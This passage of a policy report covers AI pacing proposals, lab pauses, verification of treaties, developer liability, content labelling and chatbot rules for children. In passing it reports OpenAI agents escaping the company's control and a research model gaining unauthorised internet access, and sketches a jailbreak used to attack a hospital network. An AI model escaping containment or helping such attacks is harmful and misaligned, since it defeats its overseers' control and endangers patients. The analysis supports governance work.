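Willison (2026) later reported 1,324 signatures, including one from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI itself supported the letter, saying in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. The statement commits the company to very little now, but governments may not have time to build tools for pacing development if they wait until they need them.

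Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a more definite plan in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026). He opposes a general pause but wants a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the leading companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company that built a much stronger model would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

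The wait would give slow institutions time to react. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had compared these institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

How much the wait would slow a company depends on how useful the new model is for research. Suppose the company could build its next model in 180 days with the old model's help, or in 90 with the new model's. With a 60-day wait, it does a third of the work using the old model and the rest in another 60 days using the new one, for a total of 120. If the new model would instead make the work ten times as fast, the same wait lengthens the work from 18 days to 72. The rule therefore slows companies most when AI research is accelerating fastest, which is when its supporters most want it to.

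A company could get around the law by building a series of slightly stronger models instead of a single "much stronger" one, unless the law measured the cumulative gain. The wait may also be too short for a full review like METR's in November, which lagged 16 weeks behind the models it covered.

### When OpenAI stopped

OpenAI has paused some of its own work, which shows that a leading company can stop at least briefly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to pause model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*, August 2026).

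The likely triggers for the August pause were the attack and an announcement a week earlier. OpenAI had said it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its Preparedness Framework, according to *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), a post for the campaign group ControlAI. Under the 2025 version of that framework, the company had to halt further development at the critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. But being unable to rule out a danger is different from confirming it, and OpenAI decides which applies. Bilge also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for these assessments.

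In a broader pause from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. When it resumed, it cut off live internet access during frontier training. It also built a system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to OpenAI's "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026).

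A failure of containment triggered the pause, and such failures are easier to recognise than dangerous capabilities. Engineers could also use the pause to fix the fault and restart. The pause is weaker evidence about whether a company would stop for six months over a danger it did not know how to fix, while its competitors carried on.

### Two rivals and one pause

Countries have the same difficulty. In the table, two rival countries each choose whether to pause. The numbers are invented, a higher number is better, and Country A's result comes first.

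| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gains by continuing. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B pauses, and 2 instead of 1 if B continues. B faces the same choice, so both continue and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The payoff of 4 assumes that a country would benefit from winning the race. If the winner would probably lose control of its AI, winning might be worth only 2.5, and each country would prefer to pause as long as the other did. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, seems to see it this way. He said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. A pause would then depend on trust, because with these numbers a country does better by pausing only if it is more than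 two-thirds sure that its rival will pause.

Reliable verification would provide that assurance. It would also help in the original version of the game, where cheating is tempting. Suppose both countries have agreed to pause, and B will resume at once if it catches A cheating. A gets 3 if it keeps its word, 2 if it cheats and is caught, and 4 if it cheats undetected. A therefore does better on average by keeping its word once the chance of detection passes one half. If detection takes months, that chance must be higher, because A keeps the head start it gained by cheating.

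### What inspectors could check

Very large training runs are hard to hide. On chips like those in the earlier compute example, training a model with 10^26 operations in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its cooling, they would draw about 40 megawatts, enough for some 30,000 American homes. Satellites, electricity records and chip sales could help locate such a site. A run at 10^25 operations, the level in the Sanders and Casar bill, would need a tenth of the chips and power and could fit inside an ordinary commercial data centre.

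Inspectors who find a data center still need a way to check what its chips are doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in their memory and that developers keep a log of the training. Inspectors could then rerun parts of the training to check whether the log was true. They would also have to track chip sales so that a country could not train models on undeclared chips.

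*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes further methods, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. It concludes that countries could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI by combining several methods, but that much of the technology needs more development. According to *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), RAND, an American research organisation, has since advised the US to build technology for verifying possible agreements and to improve its knowledge of the computing behind AI.

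A ban on recursive self-improvement would be harder to verify than a limit on large training runs. A model designing its successor writes code and runs experiments, which from outside the data centre looks much like serving paying customers. Inspectors would need to see the work itself, which companies and governments guard closely.

### Objections and replies

A pause holds back useful systems along with dangerous ones. The scientist Gary Marcus accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) he rejects a permanent ban by one country. The distinction is sound, because a permanent ban would give up any discovery that only a superintelligence could make, such as a new medicine, whereas a pause would only delay it.

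Supporters of a ban accept that drawback because they think the danger is very high. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking personally, told the Associated Press that the "most likely outcome" of the current path is an existential catastrophe. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) argues that governments should not wait for another warning. This is a serious objection to triggered stops, which take effect only after a danger sign appears.

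The most common objection is that rivals would continue developing AI during a pause. Casar acknowledged that people in the industry and elsewhere oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department to seek such agreements, but the domestic pause would not wait for them. The strength of the objection depends on how long the pause lasts. President Trump told the United Nations in September that the US was ahead of China "by a lot". If the lead is several months, a 60-day wait would use up only part of it, but a pause of several years could use up all of it.

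Critics also suspect the leading companies of protecting themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, "AI leaders beg", December 2026). The charge fits a general pause better than it fits the plan. If nobody could train new models above 10^25 operations but existing ones stayed on sale, the companies that already had such models would be safe from new competitors. A required wait would fall mainly on whichever company had just built the strongest model, and would give its competitors time to catch up. The plan's testing and assessment rules could still favour large companies, which can more easily afford to comply.

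## Liability for harm

A company that legally builds and releases a model may still have to pay for the harm the model causes. Liability law leaves safety decisions to the company but lets victims sue afterwards, and the threat of lawsuits is meant to make the company careful. Damages go to the victims, unlike fines for breaking disclosure laws.

### A hospital attack in court

Suppose an attacker uses a well-known trick to get past a chatbot's safeguards. The chatbot finds a flaw in a hospital's network and writes code to exploit it. The attack shuts down the hospital's computers for three days, and 12 patients suffer lasting injuries because doctors treat them late. Nobody can find the attacker, so the patients sue the developer.

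| Rule | What the patients must prove, besides their injuries | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed them a duty of care, did not take reasonable care, and so caused the injuries | Showing what a reasonable developer would have done |
| Strict liability | The law treats the developer's activity as exceptionally dangerous, and the activity caused the injuries | Persuading a court to treat AI this way |
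| Product liability | The model was a defective product, and the defect caused the injuries | Deciding how safe a general-purpose model should be |

In negligence cases, American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. For example, blocking a trick for misusing an AI model might have cost $1 million and reduced the chance of a $500 million attack by one percentage point. The expected saving would have been $5 million, so under this test the developer should have blocked the trick. The developer might reply that its competitors had not blocked it either, a defence that is more useful when industry standards are low.

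Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm its system causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts normally reserve this rule for unusual activities, such as blasting, that remain dangerous even when done carefully. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argued for extending it to advanced AI in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Training a frontier model is unusual, but a developer could object that using a chatbot is now an everyday activity.

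Product liability falls between the two, because the patients must show that the developer's product was defective but not that the developer was careless. A safeguard that anyone can defeat with a well-known trick looks like a defect, but the model's skill at finding software flaws probably isn't one, since defenders pay for the same skill.

### Why causation is hard

Under all three rules, the patients must show that the model made a difference. The attacker might have succeeded with another model or with none.

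Suppose the model raises an attacker's chance of success from 30 to 50 per cent. Of 100 attacks, 50 succeed, but 30 of those would have succeeded anyway. The chance that the model made the difference in any one successful attack is therefore 20 in 50, or 40 per cent. Courts usually require causation to be more likely than not, so without better evidence about the particular attack, every claim fails, even though 20 of the attacks succeeded because of the model. If the model had instead raised the chance of success from 20 to 50 per cent, the chance that it made the difference would be 60 per cent, and the developer could have to pay for the harm from all 50.

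The patients must also show that the developer should be liable even though an attacker committed the crime. Courts are reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's deliberate crime, but they make exceptions. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes non-binding statements on technology and English law, thinks developers could be liable where they created a "source of danger", according to the law firm A&O Shearman. American courts often ask whether the crime was foreseeable. A developer would struggle to argue that a cyberattack was unforeseeable if its own published safety framework discusses such attacks.

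Evidence is easier to get for a closed model, because the company may have kept the attacker's conversations. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on a private computer, the patients might never learn which one.

### The EU's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* moved the start date one day earlier. Unlike the AI Act, which is a regulation, the directive takes effect through laws that each member state passes. Product Law Perspective (2026) explains that older products stay under the 1985 rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones. Companies update their chatbots often, so many existing models may not stay under the old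 rules for long.

The directive defines software as a product, which settles a long argument. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than the law requires. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several rules make this easier:

- Once the patients have shown that their claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
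- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Patients might cite the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks, though courts have yet to decide whether it counts.
- If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patients need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

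The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. A third party's actions do not reduce what it owes the patients, so it would have to pay in full despite the attacker's role, and even if the hospital's own security was poor. It also cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person.

The developer's best defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This would protect it from liability for a completely new trick but not a well-known one. The relevant period lasts as long as the developer controls the product, which includes being able to supply updates, so a company that learns of a trick after release and leaves it unfixed has a weak defence.

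The hospital could not claim under the directive, which compensates only people, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they do not use purely for work. It would have to sue under national law for its ruined servers and lost income. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist's model would be exempt, but the model of a company that gives away weights to promote its business might not be, because supply can be commercial even when it is free of charge.

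A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered claims based on fault, including claims by businesses. The Commission proposed it in September 2022. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. The directive would have allowed courts to presume a link between a company's fault and its AI system's output. The hospital would still have had to prove that the output led to the damage, so the directive would not have solved the problem that the attacker might have succeeded anyway.

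### American bills

The United States has no federal law on AI developers' liability, so people harmed by AI would rely mainly on state law. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue developers in federal court. Parents can already sue the maker of a defective toy car, and Hawley compared a harmful AI system to such a car in a statement published by the Senate Judiciary Committee.

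The bill would allow claims for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, and unreasonably dangerous products. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, claimants would still have to show "proximate cause", a sufficiently close connection between the developer's conduct and the harm. Patients could therefore lose their claims because of the attacker's crime. The European directive treats claimants in this situation more generously.

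The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, describes an unusual rule that lets a claimant recover from a deployer if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. A deployer is a person or business that uses or operates the system. The rule gives businesses a reason to buy from developers that can pay, but a small software company could have to pay damages owed by a much larger one. In the hospital case, the rule might not help the claimant, because the only deployer might be the missing attacker.

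Two more senators joined the bill in March 2026. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists it as still in committee, and it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead protect frontier developers from liability when a model contributes to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection would apply only if the developer had published a safety plan and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The 12 patients could still sue a careless developer that met these conditions, but 100 patients with the same injuries could not.

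OpenAI supported the Illinois bill SB 3444, saying its approach would reduce serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in the same article, said a company's state of mind doesn't usually matter legally when the activity is highly dangerous. The bill missed its deadline and went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, 2026, *SB3444*). Illinois enacted the audit law, SB 315, instead.

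Other states are similarly divided. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes bills that would make developers and deployers jointly liable, and others that would protect companies that follow recognised risk-management practices. Weil has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability.

### When the company cannot pay

The case for relying on liability is that a developer knows its model better than any regulator does. If it has to pay for all the harm it causes, it will look for the cheapest way to prevent that harm, and Congress doesn't have to guess what the harm will be. This works reasonably well for the hospital attack if the patients can prove causation. If each of the 12 patients wins $3 million, a large developer can afford the $36 million total.

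It works badly for catastrophes. Take a company worth $20 billion whose new model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage:

- Expected harm to society: 1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion
- Most the company can expect to pay: 1% × $20 billion = $200 million

The company bears at most 2 per cent of the risk it creates, because it cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a safeguard costing $1 billion would halve the chance of disaster. It would save society $5 billion on average but the company only $100 million, so a company that considered only its own money would not buy it. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company is "judgment-proof" when it cannot pay what a court orders.

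A company worth $500 billion could expect to pay up to $5 billion and would have good reason to buy the safeguard, unless it could isolate the risky work in a subsidiary with few assets. But these figures hold only if victims always win, and after the worst catastrophes there might be no working courts to hear their claims. If victims could prove causation only 40 per cent of the time, the smaller company's expected payment would fall from $200 million to $80 million.

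Executives may also be careful because they do not want to kill anyone. This matters in practice, but it is a reason to trust those executives, not evidence that liability works. SB 3444 would further weaken the incentive liability gives companies to be careful, because it would remove liability for the largest disasters, where that incentive is already weakest.

### Insurance and punitive damages

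A government could require developers to insure against catastrophe before they release a model. The insurer would charge more for a dangerous model, so the developer would pay for the risk even if no catastrophe happened. In the example, a fair premium for $100 billion of cover would be about $1 billion. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the developer's safeguards.

Even then, the company would lose money by buying the $1 billion safeguard, which would save it only $500 million in premiums and $100 million in expected payments of its own. It would break even only with about $180 billion of cover. By comparison, the reinsurer Swiss Re put insured losses from all the world's natural catastrophes in 2024 at $137 billion.

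Insurers would find the risk of an AI catastrophe hard to price because they have no record of past ones. A single flaw in a popular model could also affect thousands of hospitals at once, so the losses would not average out as they do with house fires. If premiums did not reflect a company's precautions, insurance could make the company less careful. A government might compromise, as the United States did with nuclear power. Nuclear operators there must carry insurance and share the cost of larger accidents, up to a total of roughly $16 billion, and in return Congress capped their liability.

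Weil's other remedy is punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation, for small accidents that reveal a much larger risk. The Hugging Face attack might be such a case, since OpenAI's agents did limited damage but had escaped the company's control. The court would charge the developer for the catastrophe that could have happened, because the company might not survive a real one to pay for it.

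In the example, the company would never pay for $9.8 billion of the expected harm. If its model had a 50 per cent chance of causing a smaller accident that led to a successful lawsuit, punitive damages would have to be $19.6 billion to offset this, nearly everything the company owns. If the chance were only 10 per cent, they would have to be $98 billion. The remedy therefore works best for risks that are usually preceded by smaller accidents. It would also give companies a strong reason to hide near misses, while governments are trying to get them to report more.

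American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. For an accident that did $5 million of damage, punitive damages would usually have to be less than $50 million. *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) prevents juries from punishing a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit, who are most of the people a catastrophe would affect.

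### A duty to prevent harm

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee suggested in *Guardrails for growth* that Britain may need a statutory duty requiring AI developers to prevent harm. A company can breach a duty like this before anyone is hurt, as employers already can under British workplace law. Employers must protect workers and the public as far as is reasonably practicable, and inspectors can stop dangerous work or prosecute even if no accident has happened.

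If a regulator with similar powers learned of the trick in January, it could order the developer to fix it before the attack in March. The regulator would have to show that the developer's precautions were inadequate, but not that this inadequacy had caused a particular patient's injuries.

A duty to install the safeguard also changes the calculation for the company worth $20 billion. The company counts a lawsuit over the catastrophe at only 1 per cent of the full amount, because the catastrophe will probably never happen. But a regulator can fine the company for failing to install the safeguard even if no catastrophe happens. If the regulator had a 60 per cent chance of discovering the failure, a $2 billion fine would cost the company $1.2 billion on average, which is more than the safeguard costs.

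The duty would be hard to define because no developer can prevent all harm. A court or regulator would have to decide how much prevention is enough, and the committee lists the lack of defined risk thresholds as the first gap in British policy. The duty would also be hard to enforce against foreign developers, as would a power to demand access to models.

Parliament would also have to decide which companies owe the duty. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the businesses that deploy their systems, though those businesses are often less able to spot or prevent the danger. In the hospital case, a business that had only built a customer-service tool on the model could hardly have retrained the model to resist the trick.

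If only a regulator could enforce a duty, the 12 patients would get no compensation unless they could also sue. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists inadequate liability and redress as a separate gap and warns against relying on just one of its proposals.

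## Rules on synthetic media, manipulation and other societal harms

People who sue must show what they lost. When a forged video misleads a million voters, or people gradually stop trusting real recordings, each person's loss is usually too small or uncertain to prove in court. Governments have separate rules for societal harms like these. Some rules require labels on AI-generated content, and others restrict particular uses, such as fake sexual images, deceptive election videos and chatbots that befriend children.

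### How hidden marks work

Viewers can read a visible label, such as the word "AI" in the corner of a video, while a hidden mark is meant for software, which can detect it and warn people.

One kind of hidden mark is signed metadata, a record attached to a file that identifies it as AI-generated. The AI service calculates a digital fingerprint of the file and signs the record with a secret key, so anyone can check whether the file was later changed. IPTC (2026), a media standards body, considers the industry standard C2PA the only technology that meets the EU's criteria for such records. However, the record is separate from the picture. The legal news site Mondaq notes that the record can disappear when someone copies, reformats or re-uploads the file, and that a screenshot doesn't include it.

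A watermark is a pattern in the content, such as changes to pixels that are too small for people to see. It is harder to remove than metadata. Text has no pixels, so the model has to favour certain words instead. In a method from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a secret rule splits the vocabulary into two lists before each word, and the model leans towards the first list. Suppose the lists are equally long, so ordinary text uses the first list half the time, while watermarked text uses it 65 per cent of the time:

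- In 200 words, the detector finds about 130 from the first list. Ordinary text would reach that number by chance less than once in 10,000 passages.
- In 20 words, it finds about 13. Ordinary text would reach that number about 13 per cent of the time.

The method therefore works badly on short passages, and someone can weaken the mark by having another model paraphrase the text.

### Who must label

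China has the most complete system. Its labelling measures, issued by four government bodies and in force since 1 September 2025, require both visible and hidden labels, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*. Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it. Platforms must check each file's metadata and add a warning if they find an AI label. If they find none but detect other signs of AI, they must mark the content as suspected to be AI-generated.

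Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to put machine-readable marks on what their systems produce. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes, which the European Commission describes as images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

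These duties began on 2 August 2026. The EU's simplification package, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gave providers of systems already on sale until 2 December to add hidden marks, so that duty has only just begun to apply to most of the industry. The Act's fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million also applies to these duties, as Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

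The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to comply. Providers that sign it promise to use signed metadata and a watermark together for most content, and to offer a free detector. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. By 18 November, 103 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed the part for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). xAI and the image company Midjourney had not signed it, so they have to show regulators that their own methods are good enough.

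South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires AI businesses to tell users when a service uses generative AI and to label the output, with a clearer notice on realistic fakes. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

No federal law in the United States requires AI-generated content to be labelled. The AI Labeling Act and the Spot the Fakes Act would do so, but in August Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed both as introduced, with no further progress. California requires large AI providers to add hidden marks to AI-generated content. From 1 January 2027, it will also require large platforms to show users the information in these marks and forbid them from knowingly removing it.

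### One fake video of a candidate

Suppose that a week before an election, someone uses a commercial video generator to fake a video of a candidate accepting a bribe. The generator adds signed metadata and a watermark. The person plays the video on a laptop, films the screen with a phone and posts the recording on a social platform. The recording doesn't contain the original metadata, and the watermark may be too faint to detect. Even if the person had uploaded the original file, the platform might have removed the metadata when it compressed the video.

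| | AI company | Person who posts it | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Adds visible and hidden labels | Must declare that AI made it | Must check for labels, warn viewers and remove illegal content |
| EU | Adds hidden marks | Must label it if acting professionally; a private person probably need not | No labelling duty under the AI Act; the largest platforms must reduce risks to elections under another law |
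| South Korea | Must label it clearly | Commits a crime if it is for campaigning in the last 90 days | Must remove it if the election authorities request this |
| United States | No federal duty; hidden marks in California | Depends on the state | No federal duty to label or remove it |

It is unclear whether private individuals in the EU must label the deepfakes they share. According to Conventus Law, the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 said that someone who shared a deepfake of a mayor to criticise policy could not rely on the exemption for personal use. But the Commission's question-and-answer guidance lists making deepfakes and spreading them on social media as an example of personal use, unless the person profits from it. On that reading, an unpaid supporter could post a campaign's deepfake without the label that the campaign itself must add.

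Platforms are the other weak point in Europe. According to the law firm William Fry, a company that only passes on other people's content is not a deployer. The code encourages platforms to preserve metadata but does not require it. This seems a mistake, because most viewers see videos on platforms and few will upload them to a detector. The EU's Digital Services Act partly fills the gap by listing prominent marking of deepfakes among the measures the largest platforms can use to reduce risks to elections.

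South Korea's election law is the strictest of the four on the person who posts the video. It bans realistic AI videos for campaigning in the 90 days before a vote, even if labeled, and violators face up to seven years in prison. The ban works better than a label against a last-minute forgery, but it also covers parody that nobody would mistake for a real recording.

American courts are unlikely to accept such a ban. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes. The judge found that one violated free speech by restricting what people could post. The other required large platforms to remove or label deceptive videos, which conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for users' posts. In Congress, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would ban deceptive AI media about federal candidates, and the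 AI Transparency in Elections Act would require disclosure in political communications. Neither had advanced by August, according to Steptoe.

None of these rules helps much if the person making a fake runs an open-weight model and deletes the code that adds the watermark. A detector then finds no watermark, as it would with a real recording. If viewers learn to trust anything without a label, the rules could even make the fake more convincing.

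### Where labelling serves censorship

In China, the labels warn viewers, but combined with other rules they could also let the police trace a satirical video of a leader back to its author. The hidden label identifies the service that made the content and gives the item a reference number, and separate rules from 2023 require such services to verify their users' identities. A company may supply content without a visible label if the user asks, but it must keep a record of this for at least six months. The 2023 rules also ban synthetic content that harms the country's image, so labelling the video correctly does not protect its author.

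The European code uses similar technology but calls for less information about users. It encourages signatories to keep private details out of the metadata, and Bontcheva and colleagues state that it creates no general commitment to keep users' prompts. The main difference is in what else the law forbids. If a European labels a deepfake of a prime minister as satire, the AI Act usually requires nothing more.

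### Do labels change what people believe?

Labels reduce belief in false claims, at least in surveys. In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (2025), Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with different labels in two experiments. Every label reduced belief in the post's claim, but labels that only said AI had made the content did little to change whether people said they would share or otherwise engage with it.

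Labels seem not to make AI-written arguments less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that AI wrote it, some that a human expert did, and the rest were told nothing. The messages shifted opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to this, although about 95 per cent of those who saw one believed it.

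An argument about taxes can be equally good whoever wrote it, but a video of a bribe is evidence only if the event happened, so learning that AI made the video should destroy its value. Yet in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing, and many still relied on it when they judged the person's guilt. They included some who believed a warning that the video was fake. A label is therefore better for the candidate than nothing, but worse than removing the video before many people have watched it.

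### Persuasion by chatbots

A chatbot can also persuade people without forging anything. Hackenburg et al. (June 2026), in "AI systems out-persuade expert humans", found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donations are stronger evidence of persuasion than survey answers because the donors gave up money.

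Covert AI persuasion has so far had much less effect than open persuasion. "Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views" (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot secretly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

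The small covert effect is reassuring, although a chatbot that raised the subject itself might have had a larger one. A 1-point shift could matter in a close election if it reached every voter, but people who change their opinion on one policy may not change their vote. Outside an experiment, the 21-point result would apply only to voters a campaign could get to talk to its chatbot.

These results fit existing law poorly. The AI Act requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and since February 2025 it has banned manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. Signatories of the EU's code for advanced models must also assess manipulation as a systemic risk. These rules still allow a chatbot to make an honest case openly, which was the most effective method in the November experiment. They should allow this, since canvassers do the same. A more useful rule would require a chatbot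 to disclose who is paying for its persuasion, as many countries already require for political advertisements.

### Sexual deepfakes

Labeling fake sexual images of real people does almost nothing to protect the victims, who are humiliated even when everyone knows the images are fake. Governments therefore ban the images or the tools that make them.

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent. Lawmakers added the ban after users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026). The ban applies to systems of any size, so it covers "nudifying" apps that would never count as a systemic risk.

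A provider breaks the ban if its system is meant to produce such images, or if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get them without major technical changes and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Suppose a general image generator refuses to undress people but does so when users ask for "transparent swimwear". One unexpected failure would probably not break the law, but failing to fix the problem after complaints might. The fine can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

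The ban on use covers only deployers, so a teenager who uses AI at home to make a nude image from a classmate's photo seems to fall outside it and would face national criminal law instead. Enforcement may be slow in some countries. In November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework.

American law focuses on publication. The Take It Down Act, signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI fakes, without their consent. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, though others may have copied them by then. The Act gives the person who posted an image no formal way to contest its removal. A platform that fears a penalty may therefore delete lawful images too, and people could use false requests to silence critics.

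The DEFIANCE Act would give victims a right to sue people who knowingly make or distribute sexual deepfakes. The Senate passed it on 13 January 2026, but Steptoe's August tracker listed no vote in the House. Like the other pending bills, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless it passes.

### Children and chatbots

A child who talks to a chatbot every night may come to depend on it, or may ask it about suicide. Lawmakers have proposed a wide range of protections:

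- **Disclosure:** The Conversational AI Services Act, a US bill, would make chatbots remind minors at least every three hours that they are talking to AI. California already has a similar rule for companion chatbots.
- **Design limits:** The same bill would ban rewards that encourage longer use. The CHAT Act 2.0 would stop companion chatbots from simulating romance with minors or making them emotionally dependent.
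- **Crisis plans:** Several bills would require a procedure for users who mention self-harm.
- **Parental control:** One Senate bill would require family accounts for children and parental consent for teenagers.

The KIDS Act, which has advanced furthest in Congress, passed the House on 29 June 2026. One section requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI to minors. This disclosure is the weakest of the protections, because a child who has grown attached to a chatbot usually knows it is a machine. Limits on chatbot design address the attachment more directly, but "emotional dependence" is hard to measure.

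According to the University of Turku, China's December 2025 draft rules on human-like chatbots contain strict requirements on emotional manipulation, the protection of minors, and users' consent before companies reuse their conversations.

春夏冬 reports that on 29 May 2026, G7 ministers backed seven common principles for protecting young people online, including age checks, safety by design and parental controls. The principles are not binding. In October the ministers discussed the subject again with Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea, and France proposed an international platform for research on online risks to young people.

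Most of these protections depend on knowing which users are children. If a chatbot has 10 million users, a tenth of them minors, and an age check is right 95 per cent of the time for both groups, the check will miss 50,000 minors and wrongly treat 450,000 adults as children. Those adults may have to show identity documents to a company that also stores their private conversations. This intrusion on privacy is easier to justify for a romantic companion than for a homework tool, so the strictest checks should apply only to the riskiest services.

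### Do job losses belong in AI law?

Losing a job to AI differs from the other harms because it can happen when the model works as intended. In that case a safety test finds no fault, and labelling AI-generated content does not help the worker. The usual remedies, such as unemployment pay and retraining, help someone who lost a job to a foreign factory just as much, which is a good argument for leaving most of the subject to labour and tax law.

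Objections to regulation are weaker against rules that only collect information. Under the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, major companies and federal agencies would have to tell the Department of Labor about layoffs linked to AI, and the department would publish the totals. The figures would be rough, since a company might blame AI for cuts it wanted to make anyway, or hide AI's role to avoid criticism. But they would give lawmakers some evidence of which jobs were disappearing.

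Other bills would subsidise worker training. The AI Workforce Training Act would give employers a tax credit of 30 per cent of AI training costs, up to $2,500 per employee per year. The credit would do little for workers whom the company dismisses. The Workforce of the Future Act would instead pay for training in the industries that AI affects most.

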